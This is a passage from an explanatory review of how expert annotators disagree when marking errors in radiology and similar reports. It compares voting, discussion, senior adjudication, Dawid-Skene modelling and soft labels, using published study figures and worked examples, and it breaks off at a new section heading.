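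That is closer to the prediction for personal flags, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers completed 1,800 reviews of each kind of report. Reviewers could set an image aside as unreadable. If they did this in 100 of the 1,800 reviews, the estimate would fall to 3%, and with 120 it would be about 1%. Chance matches between added sentences also inflate the number of shared flags.

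Even a reliable 10% would not prove that the lone flags are personal. Errors differ in how easy they are to see, and a mixture of obvious and very subtle errors fits the estimate just as well:

| Assumption | One reviewer | Two reviewers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer catches every error 17% of the time | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 75% of flagged items are personal, and each reviewer catches the rest 60% of the time | 83% | 12% | 6% |
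| 16% of flagged items are obvious errors that each reviewer catches 85% of the time, and the rest are subtle errors that each catches 3% of the time | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| MAIRA-X study (split between two and three estimated) | 82% | 8% | 10% |

If some errors are harder to catch than others, reviewers can mark different errors even when every flag is correct and they all share the same standards. Counting flags can therefore rule out the idea that all errors are equally hard to catch, but it can't distinguish a subtle error from a personal preference. That would require showing each flag made by only one reviewer to the other two and asking whether they accept it. The senior panel in the MAIRA-X study did something similar for critical errors only, and it rejected some findings, which suggests that not every flag was an error that colleagues had merely overlooked.

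### Noise to remove, or information about standards?

People who build datasets have traditionally treated disagreement between annotators as noise. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) explains that if only one label can be correct, disagreement may be a sign that someone made a mistake. The practical response is to have someone check the disputed items.

Researchers who study human label variation object that annotators often have good reasons to choose different labels. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) describes the concern that, in subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech, combining labels can impose the majority's view and hide real uncertainty. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further, arguing that developers should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*) because it represents the variety of human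 values. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

The argument from values is much weaker for the facts in a radiology report. A radiologist who names the wrong vein for a catheter tip isn't expressing a minority perspective that a model ought to respect. The argument is stronger for thresholds and severity. Competent radiologists can disagree about whether a report should mention a minor abnormality, partly because they weigh the risk of missing a disease against the harm of needless tests differently.

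Classification disagreements don't fit either position well. At least one label may be wrong, which supports the noise view, but experts can also disagree because the image doesn't contain enough evidence to decide. If half of the experts see pneumonia and half see edema, a model that confidently reports either one has learned to overstate the evidence, even if its diagnosis is correct.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) count a label as an error if the annotator's reason for it was invalid, and as legitimate variation if the reason was valid. Their annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, a task called natural language inference. They explained every label, and then judged whether each explanation supported its label. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

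Asking experts for their reasons would help with span labels too, since "I didn't notice the fracture" and "I don't report old fractures" call for different treatment. But experts give no reason for a sentence they leave unmarked, so someone would first have to show them what a colleague flagged there. An expert can also give a sound reason based on a wrong observation. For example, a radiologist might correctly explain why a looped catheter is dangerous when the catheter isn't looped.

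Xu and colleagues accept that some situations require a single decision, and suggest following the example of courts, where the majority's ruling is binding but dissenting judges put their reasons on record. This suits radiology better than preserving every view equally, because a patient's catheter has to be either moved or left where it is. The approach also requires dissenters to have reasons, and a radiologist who overlooked a fracture has none. If a dataset recorded that oversight as a legitimate view, a model trained on it would learn to treat the fracture as a matter of opinion.

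## Which ways of settling disagreement work, and for which errors?

A dataset can record a dissenting radiologist's reasons, but if a model is trained on one label per sentence, someone still has to choose that label. Researchers call this step adjudication, and its simplest form is a vote.

### What a vote does when errors are rare

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 sentences, of which 250 (2.5%) are wrong. Each reviewer catches 60% of the errors and also flags 1% of the acceptable sentences, and the reviewers make their mistakes independently. One reviewer then makes 150 correct flags and about 98 false ones. Only 61% of the flags are correct, although 98% of the sentence labels are, because acceptable sentences outnumber wrong ones by 39 to 1 and flagging even 1% of them produces many false flags.

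| Rule | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Share of errors found | Share of sentence labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 150 | 98 | 61% | 60% | 98.0% |
| Majority of three | 162 | 3 | 98% | 65% | 99.1% |
| Any flag from three | 234 | 290 | 45% | 94% | 96.9% |

A majority vote removes nearly all the false flags, because two reviewers rarely make the same random mistake. But it finds few extra errors, since many real errors get only one flag. Counting any single flag as an error finds almost every real error, but most of the sentences it marks as errors are acceptable. The share of correct labels drops below the 97.5% a developer would get by calling every sentence acceptable. When errors are this rare, overall accuracy is a poor way to compare the rules.

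For a majority vote, a third reviewer has to read only the sentences on which the first two disagree, which would be roughly 313 of the 10,000. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, call this pseudo-arbitration if the third reader doesn't know what the first two disagreed about. They describe a 1978 study in which Hessel and colleagues combined eight radiologists' readings of 100 chest X-rays in various ways. Pseudo-arbitration was the most effective, with 37% fewer errors. To keep the third reviewer unaware of the dispute, a developer would have to mix the disputed sentences with undisputed ones.

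### When reviewers share blind spots

Real reviewers don't make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all of them miss the same third of the errors, and each catches 90% of the rest. Suppose also that 1.25% of the acceptable sentences are misleading, and that each reviewer wrongly flags 80% of these and no other acceptable sentences. Individually, each reviewer is still as accurate as before.

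| Rule | Flags correct, independent mistakes | Flags correct, shared mistakes | Errors found, independent mistakes | Errors found, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 61% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| Majority of three | 98% | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Any flag from three | 45% | 58% | 94% | 67% |

Three reviewers are now hardly better than one, though they agree far more often. A colleague would repeat 86% of a reviewer's flags, compared with 37% when their mistakes are independent. A developer who chose between the two groups based on agreement would pick the one with worse majority labels.

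Radiologists seem to share some of their misses but not all of them. In a study reviewed by Geijer and Geijer, Markus and colleagues checked readings of bowel X-rays against colonoscopy. Sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities found) was 68% with one reader and 82% with two. If the readers' misses had been independent, two readers should have found about 90%. In a study of lung cancer on chest X-rays by Quekel and colleagues, a second independent reader raised sensitivity from 33% to 46%, compared with the 55% expected if misses were independent. In both studies, adding the second reader also increased false alarms.

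### Two panels read the same 1,100 X-rays

The best comparison of these rules in radiology comes from Duggan and colleagues, in the same study in which they sorted disagreements into missed findings, different thresholds and different classifications. They took 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals and deliberately included many abnormal ones. They split nine board-certified radiologists into two separate groups and, for each X-ray, drew a panel of three at random from each group, so every image had six independent readings. They could then measure how often two panels using the same rule reached the same label.

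If a panel disagreed, its members discussed the image online, taking turns in random order. At each turn, a member reviewed the image and the others' labels and comments, then gave a new label with a comment. Members were anonymous to each other, so a senior or forceful colleague had less chance to dominate. Up to two rounds of discussion settled 88% of the disagreements, and the researchers resolved the rest by majority vote. One of the groups continued for up to three more rounds, but most of its changes had come in the first two.

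The table shows Krippendorff's alpha between two single readers, and then between the two panels under each rule.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any flag | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema, at least moderate | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
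| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Gaps of a few hundredths probably mean little, but several of the differences are large. Majority voting beat single readers on every finding. For fractures, where the disputes came from misses, labelling a fracture as present if any reader flagged it did much better than majority voting. In the group whose discussions the researchers traced in detail, every disputed fracture ended up labelled as present. Discussion therefore led to nearly the same agreement as accepting any reader's flag, and it took up to six more readings of the image.

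The same rule of counting any flag did not improve agreement on opacities, which was 0.43, about the same as between single readers. Readers mostly disagreed about classification, so counting any flag lets the reader with the most unusual opinion decide for each panel. A majority vote worked as well as discussion.

Discussion helped most with edema, where readers' thresholds differ. Most disputed cases ended as "absent", and in one panel, 33 of the 116 initially positive X-rays became negative. But agreement between the panels was still only 0.44. Each panel of three could settle on its own threshold, since discussion within a panel doesn't align it with the other. After discussion, one panel still reported more positives than the other for every finding except fractures, by 25 to 66 X-rays per finding.

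Scores for nodules stayed low under every rule, and discussion may have made them slightly worse. Some of that drop comes from how the researchers counted answers. Readers could answer "hedge" for a nodule, which the analysis treated as "present", and one group hedged more often after discussion. Small densities on a chest X-ray are also often impossible to identify without a CT scan, however long readers discuss them.

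On one X-ray, some readers saw a small pneumothorax at the top of the left lung and others did not. Both panels discussed it and reached opposite conclusions about whether it was there. A developer who had hired only one panel would have received a settled label, with no sign that three other qualified radiologists would reverse it.

Duggan and colleagues recommend matching the rule to the finding. For fractures, and to a lesser extent for pneumothorax, they suggest counting any flag, because a miss could harm the patient quickly. For edema and heart size, they suggest agreeing on explicit thresholds and then discussing. For opacities and nodules, they suggest that a majority may be enough, though they note that another type of scan may be needed. This advice is sensible for span labels too, but the any-flag rule would let through many more personal preferences if reviewers could flag whatever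 they liked. The X-ray readers answered six fixed questions about each image, whereas someone marking a report can object to anything in it.

### What discussion adds to a vote

It isn't clear from the chest X-ray study how often discussion overturned a majority for good reasons. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, looked at this more closely using photographs of the retina and diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it on a five-step scale. Three retina specialists first graded 1,813 images alone, then reviewed every image on which they had disagreed, partly in live sessions, until all three agreed.

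The specialists' final consensus was that 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Working alone, each specialist had found between 74% and 82% of these. Their majority vote found 185, or 88.1%. Discussion added the other 25, including 22 that the majority had graded as showing no disease. It also removed ten images that the majority had wrongly included.

Requiring fewer votes can only add flags and requiring more can only remove them, so no change to the voting rule could have done both. People who discuss an image can have reasons to move in either direction. A retina specialist examined 193 images on which the consensus reached through discussion differed from the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists. The most common reason for the difference was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (36%). Another 20% involved disagreement over whether a mark was disease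 or an artifact, such as dust on the lens, and 16% over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a hemorrhage. The consensus nearly always raised the grade where the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, and usually lowered it for artifacts.

Discussion also revealed that some of the specialists had misread their instructions. When grading swelling at the centre of the retina, they counted fatty deposits up to two optic-disc widths away, although the limit in the standard protocol was one. A vote would have kept whichever rule two of the three were using. Once the specialists noticed the difference, they agreed to follow the protocol and regraded the affected images. They also refined the boundaries between grades, and all three said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. A model that matches their consensus would therefore be grading to a stricter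 standard than most specialists apply.

The better labels also made it easier to see whether a model had improved. Krause and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen diseased image above a healthy one. For detecting mild or worse disease, higher image resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when they used the consensus as the reference standard, but by only about one percentage point when they used the majority vote. Only 3,737 development images, about 0.22% of the total, had labels settled by discussion, and the team used those to choose between versions of the model. The 1.7 million training images kept their ordinary labels. Developers who can't have experts discuss every image could likewise reserve discussion for the small set they use to compare models.

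Experts can settle disagreements without meeting in person. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, panels using a remote tool agreed closely with an in-person procedure, with weighted kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. These kappas aren't comparable with the alphas for chest X-rays. Panels with a rubric based on specific image features reached consensus in fewer rounds.

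### Seeing colleagues' marks without discussing them

A less demanding procedure lets experts see each other's marks once and then decide alone. Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, tried it on 30 chest CT scans. Four experienced chest radiologists read each scan independently and marked nodules of at least 3 mm, smaller nodules and other lesions. Each then saw the others' marks, without names, and could add, change or delete their own marks, but they didn't have to agree.

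After the radiologists reviewed one another's marks, the average kappa between pairs of them rose from 0.25 to 0.39. Of the lesions that at least one radiologist called a nodule of at least 3 mm, the share marked by all four rose from 33.8% to 45.8%. Much of that increase came from a drop in the total, from 71 to 59, because radiologists reclassified 12 lesions that only one of them had called a nodule. The number of unanimous nodules rose only from 24 to 27, and the number backed by at least two radiologists stayed at 42. Of the final 59 nodules, 17 (28.8%) still had support from just one radiologist, even though the other three had looked at the mark and could have adopted it.

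Those 17 are useful evidence about lone flags because the colleagues had been shown exactly where to look, so they can't have overlooked the lesion. They either didn't regard it as a nodule or thought it was smaller than 3 mm.

Across all types of lesion, radiologists adopted a colleague's mark 350 times and withdrew one of their own 75 times. Armato and colleagues can't tell how many of the 350 were lesions the radiologist had overlooked and how many were lesions the radiologist had seen and rejected, then accepted out of respect for a colleague. For 29 lesions, the only radiologist who had marked the lesion withdrew the mark after seeing that nobody else had made one, while at least one colleague saw the mark and adopted it. If the radiologists had been able to exchange comments, as in the chest X-ray study, they would have discovered that they were switching positions.

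### Leaving it to a senior expert

Many projects send unresolved cases to the most experienced expert. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight pathologists diagnosed 792 skin lesions. All eight agreed on 53.5% of them, and between five and seven agreed on another 37.4%. For the remaining 72 lesions, the most experienced pathologist's diagnosis became the label. This method is quick, but it lets one person decide the cases where experts disagree most. If a developer trains a model on those 72 labels as if they were as reliable as the unanimous ones, the model will learn that pathologist's habits.

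An arbiter also sees only what the others disagree about. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024; a different Wang from the TEXT2GRAD study) analysed a Chinese eye-screening program in which one grader looked at every image. A second grader checked all the images the first had called positive but only 15% of the negatives, and a senior grader decided any disagreements. If the first two made the same mistake, the senior grader never saw the image. The senior grader also never saw most of the positive images that the first grader had called negative, because the second grader hadn't checked them.

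The program produced labels for 736,083 images. Wang and colleagues had ophthalmologists recheck a sample of the images on which these labels conflicted with an AI model's answers, and estimated that 1.2% of all labels were wrong. The wrong labels included about 5,900 false positives, or 13% of all the positive labels. As in the example with 10,000 sentences, positive labels were rare, so the overall error rate was much lower than the rate among them. A second look had missed these mistakes, and many had a common cause. Of the disease-free eyes that graders had called positive, 28.5% were very short-sighted, which can change how the retina looks.

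Correcting the labels raised the model's measured sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1%. The true sensitivity is probably lower than 92.1%, because the ophthalmologists rechecked only images where the model and the label disagreed. Any correction therefore moved a label toward the model's answer, and mistakes that the model shared with the graders went uncorrected.

### Revising someone else's marks

Experts making free-form marks can also edit an earlier set of marks instead of starting again. Riley and colleagues tested this with professional translators who marked errors in machine-translated news. Three translators marked each document. One then revised their own marks and the other two revised each other's, without being told whose marks they were. Some also revised marks made by software.

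| Language pair | Whose marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | New marks per 100 earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | Their own | 81.3% | 7.8% | 10.9% | 30 |
| | A colleague's | 61.9% | 12.8% | 25.3% | 59 |
| | Software's | 48.0% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 174 |
| English–German | Their own | 83.4% | 6.4% | 10.2% | 41 |
| | A colleague's | 67.3% | 11.7% | 20.9% | 55 |
| | Software's | 47.5% | 27.6% | 24.9% | 202 |

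When translators reviewed their own error marks, they deleted about a tenth of them and added 30 to 41 new ones for every 100 original marks. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted at least twice as many. The difference gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement between two translators goes beyond one person's inconsistency.

Riley and colleagues tested whether revision improved the marks by comparing sets made by entirely different people. For Chinese–English, character F1 between the sets rose from 0.31 to 0.36 in one comparison and from 0.32 to 0.37 in the other after both sets were revised. For English–German, it rose from 0.32 to 0.39 and from 0.35 to 0.38. Some of this increase could come from extra marks overlapping by chance. But the translators' marks also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, which is harder to explain by chance. F1 stayed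 below 0.40 even with twice the work, so much disagreement remained.

The risk is that people will accept the marks already on the page. To measure this, the researchers added false marks to one document in each language pair. They picked random stretches of one or two words that none of the three translators had marked, labelled each as a major error, and mixed them with real marks. Translators left 12.8% of the false marks untouched in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. They kept a further 4–5% but changed some detail.

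A few translators accounted for much of this. The median translator kept 8.8% in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but one English–German translator kept 78.8%. A developer could plant a few false marks among the real ones to find such reviewers before relying on their approval. This test wouldn't measure the whole problem, though, because a random word marked as a major error is easier to reject than a colleague's plausible mistake.

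Software can supply the first set of marks at little cost. In all but one comparison, which was a tie, translators who started from software's marks agreed better with the revised human marks than those who started without any. They also took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German. The software had marked far fewer errors than people do, so the translators still had to find most of them. They might search less carefully if a better system appeared to have found most of the errors already.

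### Panels checked against later proof

Most of these studies measure whether experts end up agreeing with other experts. Krause and colleagues did not have a more detailed eye scan to confirm their consensus, and Duggan and colleagues did not have CT scans to confirm theirs. Krause and colleagues also scored each specialist against a consensus that the specialist had helped to form. Geijer and Geijer found the same weakness in studies of specialist second opinions, where the specialist was often also the reference standard. Where later proof existed, second opinions were more accurate than the originals in 84% of cases in one neuroradiology study and 90% in a study of children's scans. These figures favour specialist review, but they cover only patients whose diagnosis was later established, who may not be typical.

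Breast screening offers a much larger test, because undetected cancers eventually become apparent. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women screened in Norway. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either saw anything suspicious, the two discussed whether to recall her for more tests, and a third radiologist helped them decide if they couldn't agree.

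The published counts show roughly what would have happened under other rules. The table's upper figures for cancers include those that appeared within two years, or at the next screening, in women who had been dismissed after discussion. Some of those cancers were probably not yet detectable at the time of the discussion.

| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
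|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only if both readers flag | 14,204 | 2,327 to 2,381 | 16–17% |
| Recall if either reader flags | 50,022 | 3,024 to 3,418 | 6–7% |
| Discuss every flag (actual practice) | 19,780 | 3,024 | 15% |

Recalling only the women whom both radiologists flagged would have missed the 697 cancers, 23% of those detected, that only one had flagged. Recalling every woman whom either radiologist flagged would have led to two and a half times as many recalls as discussion, and found at most 394 more cancers. Discussion kept nearly all the benefit of recalling every flagged woman and avoided most of the false alarms. However, women cleared after discussion had more than twice the odds of a later cancer compared with women whom neither radiologist had flagged.

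The same approach would suit span labels when a missed error matters. In the example with 10,000 sentences, reviewers would flag about 524 between them, of which 234 would be real errors. Discussing these 5% of sentences is feasible and would give the reviewers a chance to remove most of the 290 false flags without losing the errors that only one of them noticed. They should explain their objections anonymously and look at the image again rather than only read one another's comments.

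Discussion can't help with errors that nobody flags, and the Norwegian data suggest that these are more common than they would be if radiologists made mistakes independently. If all the detected cancers had been equally easy to see, the split between one flag and two would mean that each radiologist caught about 87% of them. Both would then have missed only about 50 cancers, or about 110 counting the dismissed cases. But both radiologists had passed the mammograms of 735 women whose cancers appeared before the next screening. Most of those cancers may not have been visible. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about the later cancer could see signs of it on 20–25% of earlier mammograms. At that rate, both radiologists missed about 150 to 180 visible cancers. This estimate is rough because hindsight makes faint signs easier to see, but it also leaves out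 another 1,650 women whom both radiologists had passed and whose cancers were found at the next screening.

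## Can disagreement be modelled instead of settled?

A vote or a discussion reduces several experts' flags on a sentence to a single yes or no. A statistical model can instead give each sentence a probability of being wrong, while estimating how reliable each expert is. Another approach trains the AI model to predict how experts will divide, without deciding who is right.

### Estimating errors and error rates together

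Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate clinicians' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. In span-level supervision, knowing which sentences were wrong would let us count each expert's mistakes, and knowing the experts' error rates would let us work out which sentences were probably wrong. The method starts with a guess and alternates between these two calculations until the estimates stop changing.

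For a yes-or-no flag, each expert has a catch rate s (the share of errors they flag) and a false-flag rate f (the share of acceptable sentences they flag). The share of all sentences that are wrong is π. If experts make their mistakes independently, the probability that a given sentence is an error is

p = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

A is the chance that an error would get exactly this pattern of flags. It is the product of s for every expert who flagged the sentence and 1 − s for every expert who did not. B is the same product for an acceptable sentence, with f in place of s. The second step recalculates the rates, treating a sentence with p = 0.2 as a fifth of an error:

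s = (sum of p over the sentences this expert flagged) / (sum of p over all sentences)

The formula for f uses 1 − p instead of p, and π becomes the average of p.

In the earlier example, 2.5% of 10,000 sentences are wrong, and three experts each catch 60% of errors and falsely flag 1% of acceptable sentences. The method is given only the flags. If it starts by counting the 165 sentences with two or three flags as errors, each expert appears to catch 78% of errors. This estimate is too high because the count leaves out errors that most experts missed. With these estimated rates, the formula gives a sentence with one flag a 0.05 probability of being an error. Each such sentence then counts as 0.05 of an error, which lowers the estimated catch rate to 73% and raises the probability for sentences with one flag in the next round.

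| Flags | Sentences | Probability of an error, first round | Probability of an error, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,476 | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| One | 359 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Two | 111 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Three | 54 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The estimates eventually settle at the true rates. The final probability for a lone flag is then

(0.025 × 0.6 × 0.4²) / (0.025 × 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.975 × 0.01 × 0.99²) = 0.0024 / 0.0120 = 0.20

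A developer who labelled everything with a probability above 0.5 as an error would get the same labels as from a majority vote. The developer could also use the probabilities to decide where more work would help, because the 359 sentences with one flag contain 72 of the 88 errors that the majority missed.

### Whose flag counts for more

The method gives different labels from a vote when experts differ in reliability. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, applied this kind of model to the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three readers had checked the X-rays for thickening of the lung's lining. The last row below uses Walter and Irwig's estimates in the formula.

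| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of cases missed | 24% | 36% | 25% |
| Estimated false-flag rate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| X-rays that only this reader flagged | 23 | 59 | 21 |
| Probability that such a lone flag is correct | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

These estimates are imprecise. The standard error of Reader 2's miss rate is 17 percentage points, because only about 90 of the men had the condition. Errors in good AI-written reports are even rarer, so a developer would need a lot of text to learn how often each expert misses them. Rating severity on a four-point scale makes this harder, because the developer would have to estimate 12 error rates for each expert instead of two.

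Walter and Irwig offer other explanations for Reader 2's results. Reader 2 may have used different criteria, or Readers 1 and 3 may have shared mistakes that made Reader 2 look worse. Data from three readers can't show which explanation is right, because the model has seven unknowns and the flags provide seven independent numbers, leaving none to test the model's assumptions.

With two readers, there are five unknowns and only three numbers to estimate them from, so the developer has to bring in outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined two AI classifiers in this way, using 400 human-labelled items to set the starting estimates. *VGGSounder* (2025), which covers labels for video clips, went further and kept the answers for a trusted subset fixed throughout.

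### Confident and wrong

Known answers matter most when experts share mistakes. In the earlier example of three reviewers with shared blind spots, the method would estimate from their flags that each reviewer catches 86% of errors and almost never flags a correct sentence, when the true figures are 60% and 1%. It would assign a probability of nearly 100% that any sentence with two or more flags is an error, although only 60% of those sentences are.

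When an expert regularly notices errors that colleagues overlook, nobody confirms those flags, so the method counts most of them as false and discounts the expert's later flags too. It can assess a lone flag only from how that expert's other flags compared with colleagues' flags on the same text, so it has little evidence about an expert who has reviewed few of the same sentences as others.

The method also assumes that each sentence has one true label. If two experts differ only in their standards, the stricter one will appear to have a high false-flag rate.

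The basic method also ignores that some errors are harder to see than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance that an annotator labels an item correctly is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. At β = 0, every annotator has a 50% chance of being right. But an error so subtle that nearly everyone misses it can only be modelled with a negative β, and the formula then makes the most able expert the most likely to miss it. GLAD therefore suits ambiguous items better than subtle errors, which may explain many of the cases in radiology where only one expert flags an error.

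### From sentences to spans and outlines

Experts who mark spans choose their own boundaries, so a developer has to decide what counts as one item. Sentences are the simplest choice, but they lose the experts' boundaries. Tokens preserve these, but neighbouring tokens are not independent. If an expert overlooks a wrong 20-word sentence, a token-level version of the method counts 20 mistakes instead of one. As a result, it gives long errors too much weight and understates the uncertainty in its estimates. *BayesPath* (2026) deals with a similar problem in pathology, where one AI observer votes many times on the same slide. It scales down the votes so that together they count as a single observation.

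A list of findings can represent an omission, unlike tokens or existing sentences, because the missing text isn't there to mark. For each finding, such as the catheter's position or fluid around the lungs, the list records whether the report is wrong about it or leaves it out. Somebody has to match the experts' marks to the list first, and that step can introduce mistakes.

Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *A Bayesian Approach for Sequence Tagging with Crowds*, built a version for text in which each token is at the beginning of a span, inside one or outside. An annotator's label for a token depends on the true label and also on the label the annotator gave the token before. The model can therefore learn that one person tends to run spans on too long and another tends to split them. They tested it on crowd workers' marks, using correct labels for comparison. The scores are F1, in percent:

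| | Names of people, places and organisations | Patient groups in medical abstracts | Arguments for or against a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average span length, in tokens | 1.5 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| Majority vote on each token | 65 | 64 | 35 |
| Dawid and Skene on each token | 74 | 69 | 47 |
| Sequence model | 77 | 73 | 60 |

The sequence model helped most with arguments, which have the longest spans, though that test set had only 100 items. Compared with voting, it reduced the arguments missed entirely from 14 to 3 but raised the false ones from 4 to 20. The model and the best single worker both scored 60 on this task, but a developer without correct labels wouldn't know which worker was best. In a simulation that started with few labels, the Dawid and Skene method did no better than voting at first.

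Doctors who outline tumours on scans have the same boundary problem, and researchers often combine their outlines with an algorithm called STAPLE. *On the objectivity, reliability, and validity of deep learning enabled bioimage analyses* explains that STAPLE alternates between estimating the true outline and estimating each expert's sensitivity and specificity. This is much the same as Dawid and Skene's procedure, applied to pixels. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* describes how STAPLE can also favour giving neighbouring pixels the same label.

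The result is a map of probabilities, and someone still has to choose a cut-off. The radiotherapy study used 0.95, while *Blinded, bias‐controlled multi‐rater evaluation of human‐versus‐AI brain metastasis segmentation* used 0.5, which generally gives a larger outline from the same probabilities. The brain metastasis study then scored three physicians and an AI model against a consensus built from the physicians' own outlines, which gives the physicians an advantage.

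### Reviewing most cases only once

Having three experts read everything is expensive. A 2024 method for radiology peer review, the Bayesian Inter-Reviewer Agreement Rate (BIRAR), uses three reviewers on a small sample to estimate how often reviewers are wrong. One reviewer then reads each remaining case, and the method converts each disagreement with the first radiologist into probabilities of who is right. In one example, the first radiologist grades a finding as 0 and the reviewer grades it as 1. The method gives a 60% probability that the reviewer is right, 34% that the first radiologist is right, and 6% that neither is.

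BIRAR's developers tested it on 100 simulated radiologists who each made errors in 17% of cases. With 9,000 reviews, counting every discrepancy with a single reviewer as an error overestimated the error rate by 9.4 percentage points, because the reviewers' own mistakes counted against the radiologists. Majority panels overestimated it by about 3 points, even with three times as many reviews. BIRAR used 9,000 reviews, including 900 for the triple-read sample, and underestimated the rate by 0.6 points.

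The same split would suit a span-labelling project that can collect overlapping labels on only a few hundred reports. But the simulated reviewers made mistakes at preset rates, so the test did not cover errors that reviewers tend to share, which would mislead BIRAR as they mislead Dawid and Skene's method. BIRAR also needs a separate triple-read sample for each type of finding. Its accuracy is in estimating a radiologist's overall error rate, and a result of 60% to 34% still leaves a particular disputed reading unresolved.

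### Training on the share of experts

A soft label can record the share of experts who flagged something. If one of three did, the target is 1/3, and the model does best in training by predicting 1/3. It therefore learns to predict what experts will say, which is different from estimating the probability that the text is wrong. In the example with 10,000 sentences, one flag gives a soft label of 0.33 and an error probability of 0.20, while two flags give 0.67 and 0.97.

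Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 contest in 14 languages, applied soft labels to spans. Annotators marked unsupported text in AI-written answers, and each stretch received a probability based on their votes. Contestants had to predict these probabilities as well as the text that more than half of the annotators had marked. According to *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), the organisers scored the probabilities by rank correlation. This rewards a system for ranking the stretches correctly by probability, even if all its probabilities are far too low.

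*CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes an entry that collected 12 annotations from language models and based each token's probability on how many of them marked it. But a model's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to human disagreement. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on comments that three people had labelled as sexist or not. On most test sets, variation in its answers identified disputed comments no better than a simple model based on word counts.

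Soft labels work well when many people have labelled each item. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on photographs that each had many human labels. Training on soft labels rather than majority labels brought predictions much closer to the spread of human answers (a loss of 0.51 compared with 0.73) and raised accuracy by about one percentage point.

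Three experts give a much rougher estimate. If 30% of all radiologists would flag a sentence, three chosen at random will all leave it unflagged 34% of the time, and at least two will flag it 22% of the time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that when each image had only 5 to 50 labels, showing the model one person's label at a time, and changing it on each pass through the data, worked better than showing it the share of people who chose each label. With five labels, this reduced the loss from 0.59 to 0.56. On average, both methods train the model toward the same target, so the gain probably comes from the model fitting a noisy share less closely. They did not test fewer than five labels per image.

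Bazaid and Zubiaga's data are closer to a typical expert project, with three annotators for each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Models trained on soft labels predicted the majority's answer about as well as models trained on majority labels. Soft labels usually brought predictions closer to the share of annotators choosing each label on disputed comments, but further from it on unanimous ones. The models had become less certain in general without learning which comments people dispute. The best model scored 0.67 at telling disputed comments from unanimous ones, where chance is 0.5 and the word-count model scored about 0.60.

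Other comparisons give mixed results. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tested models on finding arguments with an unstated part. Soft labels raised the share of implicit cases found from 61% to 71%, and these were the cases annotators disputed most, though the two models also had different training objectives. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), models trained to count an emotion as present if any annotator marked it had the highest F1, while models trained on soft labels better predicted the share of annotators who marked each emotion. Developers should therefore first decide whether they need accurate yes-or-no decisions or accurate predictions of disagreement.

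### Predicting each expert

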